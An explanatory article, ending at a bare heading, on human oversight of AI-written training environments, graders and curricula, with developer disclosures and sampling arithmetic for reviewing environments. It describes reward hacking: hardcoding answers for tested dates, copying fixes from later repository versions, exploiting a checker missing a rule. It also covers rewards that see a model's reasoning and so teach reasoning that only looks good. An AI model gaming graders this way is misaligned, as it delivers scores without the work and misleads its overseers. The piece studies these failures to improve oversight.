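# Human oversight of training curricula designed by AI systems for their successors

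## How an AI system comes to design another model's training

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn in two broad phases. A developer first trains a model to predict text. In the second phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts exercises, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. People used to write nearly all of the exercises and scoring rules, but AI systems now write a growing share of both, so one model influences what a later model learns. Human oversight of such training means understanding it, checking it and taking responsibility for it.

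The wider idea is recursive self-improvement, which *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes as an AI system creating a better one, which then does the same. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) traces the idea to Good's 1965 discussion of machines that help design more capable successors. It adds that the process need not involve a single program rewriting its own code, and that an account of it has to specify how much humans are involved and where. Those details also matter when a model writes practice material, which is one of the more ordinary ways for it to take part.

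### One coding task

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe the standard parts of a training setup. A model practises in an environment, which consists of the actions it can take and whatever determines their results. A task is one exercise within the environment, made up of an instruction and a grader. The grader is the program, model or written rubric that scores an attempt, and the reward is the resulting number.

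Suppose a software library has a function for counting the days between two dates, and it is off by one whenever a leap day falls between them. The environment is a copy of the library on an isolated virtual computer, where the model can read files, edit them and run commands. The instruction is the text of a bug report. The grader runs regression tests to check that whatever worked before still works, and a few focused tests to check the reported error. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) describes this arrangement of tests for bug reports from real open-source projects. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

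To learn from this, the model attempts the same task several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each word, or piece of a word, with some randomness. A widely used training rule, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares the attempts with one another. In the form given by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, attempt *i* enters the update with the weight

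$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Suppose that two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. A passing attempt therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and a failing one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the passing attempts more probable and the text of the failing ones less so. The same weight applies to the whole attempt, so a clumsy or needless step in a passing attempt gains strength along with the repair. Some variants skip the division, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain. That would give +0.75 and −0.25 here, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.

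Nothing in this calculation refers to the bug. It contains eight numbers, and all eight came from the grader. Suppose further that one of the two passing attempts really repaired the function, while the other merely wrote in the right answers for the particular dates that occur in the tests. Both get +1.73. Now the grader's author adds one more test, which picks its dates at random:

| Attempt | Reward, original tests | Weight | Reward, with the added test | Weight |
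|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +2.65 |
| Writes in answers for the tested dates | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Each of the six others | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

The shortcut goes from strongly encouraged to discouraged, although the model, the bug and the instruction have not changed. Taking such a shortcut is called reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work that the task's author meant to require. Interviewees consistently told Barber and Denain that resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. One example they gave was a model looking up later versions of the repository, which already contain the real fix.

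A sound grader can also leave a great deal out. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, recommend running tests as the main reward for program repair wherever tests exist, but they note that a program can meet its functional requirements and still have security flaws, run slowly or be hard to read. If no part of the reward measures those qualities, training puts no direct pressure on them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, similarly rewarded DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, for correct final answers in a required format and placed no constraint on the reasoning in between. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single response.

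Whoever writes the task and the grader largely determines what the model learns. The model learns behavior they reward by mistake as readily as what they intended.

### From a task to a curriculum

A task also has to be neither too easy nor too hard for the model being trained. If all the model's attempts at a task fail, or all pass, every reward equals the mean and the update is zero. Bay and Yearick give the probability of such a group as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where *p* is the model's chance of success and *G* is the number of attempts. With eight attempts, this probability is 10% for a task that the model solves one time in four and 66% for a task that it solves one time in twenty. Across a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates, the overall share of such groups was 44%.

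A person or program has to keep choosing what a model trains on. A curriculum is the selection, mix and order of environments and tasks used in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple one for an office assistant. Training starts with 80% short tasks in a single application and 20% longer ones, moves up a level once the model succeeds on more than 70% of tasks at its current level, and always includes 10–20% easier material so that the model does not forget it. Other curricula adjust themselves, as in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a formula makes an environment harder when the model's success rate is above a target of about one half and easier when it is below.

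Writing tasks one at a time soon becomes impractical, so the usual solution is a generator, a program or model that produces many environments or tasks from a short specification. For bug repair, the specification might ask for 500 well-tested open-source projects, each with one broken function, a matching bug report and the project's existing tests as the grader. Li and colleagues distinguish between building environments from code or other explicit rules and having a neural network simulate the environment itself. The distinction matters to a reviewer, who can at least read a program but has no comparable text to read for a neural network.

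### Five degrees of delegation

People can hand over more or less of this work. The date library gives a rough scale:

1. People write everything. A programmer chooses the library, writes the bug report and the tests, and decides how often the task appears in training.
2. AI drafts, and people approve each item. A model proposes the bug report and the tests. The programmer reads them, runs them, and accepts or rejects that one task.
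3. People write the specification and AI fills it in. The programmer asks for 500 broken repositories and perhaps looks at a few of them.
4. AI redesigns the generator from the learner's failures, and people see summaries. If the learner does badly on time zones, the AI system orders more time-zone bugs for the next round, and the programmer gets a report that it has done so.
5. AI also chooses the goals. It settles whether the next model should practise bug repair at all, or something else that nobody had asked for.

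*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) contains a small example of AI filling in a human specification. An AI agent receives a one-sentence description of a skill for a four-legged robot and writes the function that computes the reward. A separate program trains the robot's controller on that reward, then scores the result with a separate, fixed measure. People had to add this safeguard, which is useful because it keeps the AI-written reward from being used to evaluate the training it shaped.

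Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, went further and let a model adjust the generator that makes its own training puzzles. In each puzzle, several agents on a grid must reach their goals without colliding or falling into holes. After each round of training, the current model receives a breakdown of its failures and sets three numbers for each of eight grid sizes: the share of puzzles at that size, the density of holes, and the proportion of puzzles in which an agent has to wait for another. The generator uses those 24 numbers to produce 4,000 puzzles for the next round. The researchers still constrained the settings, kept the validation puzzles the same in every round, and wrote the reward, which begins with eight strict checks that a solution is valid.

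A single project can therefore sit at different points on the scale for different parts of its training. Chen and colleagues delegated the mix of puzzles but no part of the reward. The list above ranks an AI system that writes graders to a human specification lower than one that rearranges puzzles under a human-written reward, but given how the update works, the grader-writing system may well have more influence over what a model learns. It helps to ask separately who wrote the tasks, who wrote the graders and who chose the mix.

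Letting AI systems set the goals remains the most speculative step. Der Spiegel (2026) reported the argument that today's models cannot on their own break a single instruction, such as "develop a superintelligence", into smaller tasks, and that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve.

In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which uses a different five-level scale. According to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), Level 1 is AI carrying out upgrades that people designed, and Level 5 is AI redesigning the improvement process itself. The researchers placed 75.4% of 491 existing papers on the two lowest levels and 5.9% on the highest. But their Level 5 still allows people to set objectives, protect evaluations and veto releases, so it does not match the last degree in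 the list above. People could have a good deal of control or very little over a system at a high level on that scale.

The word "successor" needs some care too. For Chen and colleagues the successor is the next checkpoint, a saved version of the same model after another round of training. Conitzer is concerned with the next generation, a new and better system. DeepSeek's work shows both: Guo and colleagues list three intermediate checkpoints on the way to the model DeepSeek-R1, and they also describe R1 as inheriting its reasoning abilities from a predecessor, R1-Zero. (Some researchers stretch "recursive self-improvement" to a third case, which *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes, in which an AI system rewrites prompts or tools while the model stays frozen. That involves no training and so no successor in the present sense.)

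For oversight, redesigning training between generations differs from redesigning it between checkpoints mainly in when the developer pauses. A new generation gives the developer an obvious occasion to stop, test and decide whether to release the model. Between checkpoints there may be no such occasion, and a loop of training and redesign can run for many rounds before anyone checks it. Even between generations the pause may come late, since The Rundown AI notes that an agent working only inside a laboratory could shape later models before any public release.

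### Where a person can look

A person can examine AI-designed training at four points: the specification or generator, the individual environments, the training run and the finished model.

The specification takes the least effort to read. It may be a paragraph of instructions or the 24 numbers of the grid puzzle. But a reviewer who reads only the request for "a bug report and tests" can't tell whether the resulting tests are good, and won't learn that the leap-year tests cover only three dates.

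A programmer can check an individual environment by reading its tests and trying to pass them without fixing anything. Barber and Denain also mention the blind solve, in which another person attempts the task to confirm that it is possible. These checks take human time for every item. Some properties also belong to the collection as a whole. Li and colleagues find that methods for checking correctness are well established, but methods for judging diversity, complexity and realism are under-researched.

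During the training run, a person can follow the rewards and read a sample of attempts. Rewards can rise because of reward hacking as well as real improvement, so the design-training scheme in *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* keeps a second score, from an expert or from an AI judge that takes no part in the training. If an environment's reward climbs while the second score stays flat, the system sets the environment aside for human review. This lets people focus on suspicious environments, but it is only as reliable as the second score.

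Tests on the finished model come closest to measuring the behaviour that finally matters, but they are the least useful for finding its cause. Testing between training stages makes causes easier to find. Guo and colleagues found that the first checkpoint after R1-Zero scored 71.7 on a test of instruction-following, up from 46.6, while its score on the mathematics competition fell from 77.9 to 59.0. They attributed the drop to the small dataset used at that stage, which they could do because the stage was separate from the others. In a run that mixes thousands of environments, no such clean comparison is possible, and a bad habit in the finished model could have come from any of them, or from several together.

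Legibility is how far someone can work out what a curriculum teaches by examining it. Accountability is the existence of an identifiable person or body that must explain a training decision and bear its consequences. The date library shows how a task can be legible without anyone being accountable for it. Suppose that a generator produced the task, and that the instruction and tests are short and clear. The task is legible because any competent programmer could see within minutes that writing in three answers would earn full marks. But if no one approved the task, and no one has the job of explaining why it was in the training, no one is accountable for the habit the model picked up from it.

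A named engineer might sign off a whole batch of training tasks, and be accountable for it, after reading almost none of the many thousands of lines of model-written code that grade them. That engineer could not have said beforehand what the batch would teach. A programmer who writes a task by hand usually provides both accountability and understanding, because they know what the tests check and can answer questions about them. Once people approve specifications instead of tasks, a developer has to arrange for each separately.

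## What developers and environment builders report

Developers rarely publish what share of a model's tasks and graders came from AI, so it is hard to tell how far they have moved along this scale of delegation. The most direct evidence is in the technical reports on training that Chinese companies publish when they release their models' weights (the trained parameters). In the reports that give details, AI writes much of the practice material for agents (models that work through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line) and does most of the checking described. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has published figures on its own use of AI, but they cover code and research, not environments.

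### Counts of AI-written tasks

Liu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, list the agent tasks on which the company DeepSeek trained its model of December 2025:

| Kind of task | Number | Environment | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | real | AI-written |
| Fixing bugs in software | 24,667 | real | from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | from the internet |
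| General, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | AI-built | AI-written |

AI wrote the instructions for 64% of these 85,267 tasks but built the whole environment for only 5%. Either figure could be reported as the share that AI made. The label "real" also covers some AI work, because an agent running on DeepSeek's own model installed the software and got the tests running for the bug-fixing tasks.

The general tasks show how AI can make an environment from scratch. One of them is to plan a three-day trip starting in Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's restaurant bills must stay under 350 yuan. DeepSeek wanted tasks like this, where a plan that meets all the conditions is hard to find but easy to check.

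To make such a task, an agent starts from a category like trip planning, fills a database with information from the internet, and writes tools that a model can use to query it. It then writes a simple task and two programs, one to solve the task and one to check solutions. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises either program until the solution passes. It then makes the task harder and repeats the process. DeepSeek ran training on the resulting tasks and kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

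These checks are good at catching broken tasks but much weaker at catching tasks that run with incorrect rules. The same agent writes both programs and is allowed to change either, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other. For example, if the checker omits the rule against repeating a restaurant, a correct plan still passes and the checks don't reveal the error. A model in training can then earn full reward for a trip plan that has every dinner at the same restaurant. The one-in-100 filter doesn't catch this error either, because a missing rule makes a task easier to pass.

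The bug-fixing tasks had a more reliable check because it used fixes from real projects, which existed before anyone thought of using them for training. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the project's own fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before. For web searches, a verification agent kept a question only if the stated answer was right and the answers proposed by several other agents were all wrong. DeepSeek's description of these pipelines doesn't mention anyone reading individual tasks, though companies don't necessarily write down every check they make.

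A small share of the tasks can matter a good deal. When DeepSeek trained a model only on the general tasks, the 5% that AI built from scratch, the model improved substantially on three tests of tool use. Training only on search and coding did not improve those scores.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, lists 50,000 general tasks with synthesised environments and instructions, eleven times the figure DeepSeek reported a month earlier. Xiaomi's training for coding agents used roughly 120,000 environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes an open-source generator that produced 1,000 environments with databases. Its graders use both a language model's judgment and a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. The paper also mentions a similar, earlier pipeline from the Tongyi team at Qwen, Alibaba's family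 of models, which produced examples for a model to imitate instead of tasks for reinforcement learning.

These figures don't show a reliable trend, because environments hold different numbers of tasks. Barber and Denain found that a coding environment commonly holds a single task, while one that simulates office software may hold hundreds. DeepSeek's general environments hold 2.4 tasks on average. The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of the amount of practice, and a worse one of how much a reviewer would have to read.

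### A model trained to write tasks

Nine months later, DeepSeek went further. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company used a standard training method and put its effort into automated production of data and environments, which it credits with "essentially all of the observed gains". DeepSeek is explaining its own results, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, environments are where a company would most want to save human time.

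DeepSeek now trains its model to construct tasks, rewarding it when a task is difficult and when the problem, the environment and the grader have no critical flaw between them. For coding, the work passes through several agents:

1. One agent decides whether a software project can run in isolation and whether a program can check the results. It picks a starting point in the project's history, designs possible assignments and writes the points on which to grade them.
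2. Another agent builds the environment, tests it and removes traces that could give away the solution.
3. Several different agents attempt the task.
4. An inspection agent studies the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, mismatches between the instruction and the grading, and openings for reward hacking.
5. If the task fails inspection, a repair agent fixes it and adjusts its difficulty, and the task goes back for another check.

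This is an improvement on only requiring two programs to agree. An inspector that compares the grader with the instruction might detect the missing restaurant rule, and one that reads the attempts might detect a model exploiting the gap. DeepSeek also audits tasks again using the attempts from each later training run. But its account of the pipeline omits how often the inspector misses a flaw, so outsiders can't judge how many bad tasks get through.

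People are involved mainly at the start, when employees and outside partners use the latest model in their ordinary work and voluntarily send back records, complaints and failures. The pipeline turns these into simulated tools and new exercises, favouring complex tasks and those on which the model did badly. This comes close to the fourth degree of delegation in the date-library example, where AI reshapes the practice material around the learner's failures. People designed the pipeline and decided what it should reward, but DeepSeek's description again mentions no one who approves individual tasks. The company concedes that the model's ability to build its own tasks "remains far from perfect".

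### Buying tasks from people

Many tasks still come from outside suppliers, who employ people to write them. Barber and Denain's interviews, published in early 2026, give the best view of that market, although the 18 interviewees were not a random sample and nine of them answered only in writing. Their accounts are good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but only weak evidence of how common each problem is.

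They described quality control as the main limit. One founder said that finding experts was manageable, but supervising them and checking their work was hard. Graders seldom work the first time, and another founder spoke of "many many iterations" to protect them against reward hacking. Reward hacking remained the top concern even though models had become better behaved over the previous year.

A researcher at one of the newer AI labs worried instead about how to make sure that contractors were "not just using LLMs". Nobody gave a figure for how often contractors do this. If some hand in a model's work as their own, a developer's records will understate AI's part in the curriculum and name a human author who can't explain the grader. Another researcher complained that everyone who clones a website for training ends up with a buggy, AI-coded copy, and that many useless environments were in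 circulation as a result.

Suppliers don't always know how customers use their environments. One founder said it would be hard to tell whether customers used an environment for reinforcement learning or to generate good examples for a model to imitate. Tracing a model's bad habit to its source would therefore require information from both the supplier, who may know only how the grader works, and the developer, who may know only what it trains.

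Interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases it reaches $20,000. A simple website replica costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack about $300,000. AI generation is far cheaper. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compared four ways of generating environments, each of which had to produce 100 that passed automatic verification. Each method needed 194 to 210 drafts and 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process), or about 23,000 to 29,000 tokens per accepted environment. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each environment would cost less than 30 cents. The bought tasks may well be harder and better, but with a price gap of several hundred times, AI-generated ones could be worth using even if many are mediocre.

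Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task. This gives developers a strong reason to discard tasks that teach nothing, even cheap ones, but much less reason to discard a task that teaches the intended skill along with a bad habit, because the model still learns the skill.

### Anthropic's figures

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave the most detailed public account by a leading developer of AI's role in the developer's own work. As of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

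Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, calculated that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output if the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones (Kwa, 2026). He added that some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

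Neither number measures AI's share of curriculum design. A company's codebase includes products and internal tools as well as training infrastructure, and some lines can affect a model's behaviour far more than others. AI could write nearly all the code for an environment after a person had chosen the task and worked out the grading, or it could write only a few lines that decide which of 50,000 tasks a model practises. The 80% figure is therefore consistent with AI making very few of the important decisions about training, or most of them.

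Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the volume of code grew. The company explains this with Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace. For example, if writing code took 80% of the time and reviewing it took 20%, making writing ten times faster would make the whole process only 3.6 times faster, and review would take up 71% of the remaining time. People under pressure to go faster will then look for ways to spend less time on review. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer already reads every proposed change before it can be merged.

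One employee quoted in the essay said of days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." A single remark is weak evidence, but it suggests that people can lose track of work they are responsible for.

Anthropic's automated research project comes closer to the design of training. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The project measured success as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

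$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance gap in about a week, and a team of Claude agents recovered 97%. The gap is the difference between the weak supervisor's own score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If those scores were 60 and 80, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4.

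The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working 40 hours each would have worked 80 hours. The result also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic releases. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, and extra hours alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This gave them a great deal of control, because the rubric defined success for the agents, as a grader does for a model in training. A person who had read none of the 800 hours of experiments could still know what the agents were trying to maximise. If the agents had also written the rubric, the 97% result would have been much harder to interpret.

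Anthropic has some evidence on whether AI could take over more of the decisions about research direction. It selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked various models what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases and the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 in 64%. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The test therefore shows that models improved over time, but not that they choose better than researchers.

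### What an outside evaluator was allowed to show

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment. Its access was unusually deep, and the data it saw included measurements of reinforcement learning, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

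METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the team concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers saw early signs of this.

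Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated what it would take to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra is at METR but took no part in the assessment. Computing power also drives progress, so doubling the rate through better methods alone means finding those methods two to three times as fast. Experiments need computing power as well as labour, and in a simple economic model that weights the two equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the estimate to very roughly ten because ideas become harder to find. If researchers do get ten times as much done, each piece of work receives a tenth of their attention, unless they use some of the time they save for checking.

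The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its findings, both in that report and in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, but it could not reveal the redacted material. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety.

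Curricula would probably be at least as hard to open to outsiders. If DeepSeek is right that environments and data account for nearly all of its recent gains, competitors would want a detailed description of them. Barber and Denain's interviewees named confidentiality as one reason developers build environments in-house. METR had deep access, but its published figures do not separate the stages of training, so the public cannot learn from them how much AI-written environments contributed.

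An outside review of curricula would also require different work from METR's, which mostly involved studying summary measurements and talking to staff. To find a checker with a missing rule, someone has to read the checker or study the attempts that passed it. An evaluator could do that for a random sample of tasks and publish only the share with serious flaws, which would reveal very little to competitors. The public would still have to trust the evaluator's judgment, but it would have a number that no developer's technical report discussed here provides.

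### A forecast from 2025

*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that AI systems would struggle for some time to build good environments mostly by themselves, though it expected them to help people build environments before then. It estimated that human engineers take perhaps a few days to build a new class of high-quality environments, so AI would need to be 80% reliable on tasks that take humans about 24 hours. The post guessed that reaching this level might take three years.

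That now looks too slow. Anthropic cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours with 50% reliability, and that this length was doubling about every four months. The length at 80% reliability is shorter, but even if it were only a fifth as long, a little over three hours, three more doublings would bring it past 24 hours by about spring 2027.

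Production has moved even faster. DeepSeek was using AI-built environments before the end of 2025, and by September 2026 its agents were building, inspecting and repairing them. Redwood Research could fairly reply that its guess was about new classes of good environments, whereas DeepSeek's engineers designed the pipelines its agents work in. The guess was wrong about volume, but it is harder to judge on quality, because the developers' evidence is mainly that models trained on these environments score higher, and a model can score higher while also learning things nobody wanted.

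The post's larger claim was that better environments probably wouldn't push progress above its existing trend. According to METR, Anthropic's progress rose above trend starting in October 2025. People inside the company may be able to say whether environments contributed, but nobody can determine that from the published evidence.

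## The arithmetic of reviewing thousands of environments

By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag, and problems appeared faster than people could fix them. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the process.

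Suppose a developer has 10,000 environments with one task each, and a competent reviewer needs two hours to read the instruction and the grader, run them, and try to earn the reward without doing the work. Reviewing everything would take 20,000 hours, or about eleven person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. If each environment took half an hour instead of the assumed two, the total would fall below three person-years, and if each took a full working day, it would rise to 44. A large company could staff the eleven person-year review once, but if it replaced the whole collection every month, it would need more than 130 full-time reviewers.

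### What a random sample can reveal

The obvious saving is to review a random sample. If a share *p* of the environments is flawed, each one drawn has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, and the chance that all *n* are sound is close to (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of drawing at least one flawed environment is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If 1% of the environments are flawed and 300 are reviewed, the chance that the sample includes at least one flawed environment is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. So 600 hours of work will very probably reveal that something is wrong. But the sample will contain only about three of the 100 flawed environments, and the other roughly 97 will go into training unreviewed.

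| Flawed environments among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes any | Flawed environments left unseen, on average | Sample needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 970 | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | 97 | 294 |
| 5 | 14% | 4.85 | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.97 | 9,500 |

Sampling is good for estimating the rate of common faults but bad for finding rare ones. If 30 of the 300 sampled environments are flawed, the true rate across the collection is probably between 7% and 14%, which is precise enough to act on. If all 300 are sound, the collection could still easily contain 100 flawed environments. If it contained only five, a developer would have to review nearly half the collection to have a good chance of seeing even one.

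During its freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. At that rate, a reviewer would probably encounter a flawed environment within the first ten.

Two more of Anthropic's mistakes fall at opposite ends of the table. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that in about 8% of the attempts used to train Claude Mythos Preview, a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because a model whose reasoning affects its score may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes that reasoning less informative to people who read it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that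 someone who checked 100 random examples would probably have caught the error. By the formula, the chance is 99.98%. An earlier error of the same kind had affected fewer than 0.01% of examples, so the same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching it. Redwood Research adds that the rarer error could still have influenced the model because it occurred near the end of training.

The 8% error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, before anyone caught it. A few hours of sampling would have been enough to find it if the reviewer had known that exposed reasoning was a fault.

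### Acceptance sampling

Factories faced this problem long ago. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, traces the usual solution to Harold Dodge and his colleague Romig, whose methods the US military used to test bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet destroys it, so inspectors couldn't test them all, but skipping tests entirely would have risked failures in battle. They tested a random sample from each lot and accepted or rejected the whole lot based on the result.

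A sampling plan consists of a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*, the largest number of defective items the sample may contain if the lot is to pass. For a lot of *N* items of which *D* are defective, *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on these methods, gives the chance of acceptance as

$$P(\text{accept})=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\frac{\binom{D}{i}\binom{N-D}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

Each term is the number of samples that contain exactly *i* defective items, divided by the number of possible samples. When *c* is zero and the lot is large, the result is close to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the simpler expression above.

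Suppose the developer reviews 300 environments and accepts the collection if no more than six are flawed. A collection with 1% flawed passes 97% of the time, one with 2% flawed passes 61% of the time, and one with 4% flawed passes only 4% of the time. This is a good plan by industrial standards, which usually allow a 5% chance of rejecting a batch of the agreed quality and a 10% chance of accepting one that is clearly too bad. But the plan nearly always accepts a collection with 100 flawed environments, because it is only designed to judge the collection as a whole.

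A stricter version, rectification sampling, requires inspectors to check every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones. With the same plan and perfect inspectors, the average share of flawed environments that remain can't exceed about 1.2%, however many were flawed to begin with. This adds a lot of work. If 2% were flawed, reviewers would read about 4,100 of the 10,000 environments on average. Anthropic's freeze resembled the second half of this procedure, since the company let flagged environments back in only after their owners had fixed them and the environments had passed a new review.

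It is hard to say what rate of bad environments would be safe, because they all train the same model and a small number of bad items can matter even in a very large training set. A manufacturer can usually say what defect rate it will tolerate, because one defective bullet does not make the others worse.

The theory also assumes that defects are independent, but environments from one generator tend to share their faults. Suppose 100 generators each produced 100 of the 10,000 environments, and one generator leaves the same hole in every grader it writes. Again 1% of the collection is flawed. A random sample of 300 environments still has a 95% chance of including a flawed one, but if a reviewer reads all 300 environments from just three generators, the chance is 3%. A reviewer who instead reads one environment from each generator will encounter the flaw within 100 readings, and correcting the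 generator repairs all 100 of its environments. Clustered faults can therefore be easier to deal with than scattered ones, but only if the developer has recorded which generator made each environment.

Past quality is a weaker guide here than in a factory. Dodge recommended in 1942, in a passage that NIST quotes, that inspectors check less when earlier inspections have gone well. This is sensible when a supplier's machines stay the same from month to month. But if an AI system rewrites the generator between rounds, the earlier inspections covered a generator that no longer exists, so checking less is risky.

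### Reviewers who miss flaws

All of these figures assume that reviewers recognise every flaw they look at. If they catch only a share *d* of those flaws, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With *d* at 70%, the 95% chance in the example becomes 88%. The effect on a full review is worse, because 30 of the 100 flawed environments would remain after eleven person-years of reading.

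Software engineers miss flaws of this sort. SWE-bench Verified is a public test of bug repair, built from real projects in much the same way as bug-repair training environments. Its makers started with 1,699 problems, had three experts review each one independently, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of these 500 that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems and found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

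That is 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The 59.4% overstates the overall rate, since OpenAI audited the problems most likely to be faulty. But the 82 give a minimum for the share of flawed problems that the reviewers missed. Even if all 1,199 discarded problems were flawed, the original screening missed at least 82 of 1,281, or 6%. The true figure is higher if some of the discarded problems were sound or if the other 362 contain more faults. In the example of 10,000 environments, three people reading everything would take 60,000 hours and, at that rate, still miss six or more of the 100 flawed environments.

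Adding reviewers helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. Three people who each miss 30% of flaws at random will together miss under 3%. But if all three misunderstand the task's purpose in the same way, the third review adds almost nothing. The same problem arises when an AI system reviews tasks that a similar system wrote.

### Faults that no single environment contains

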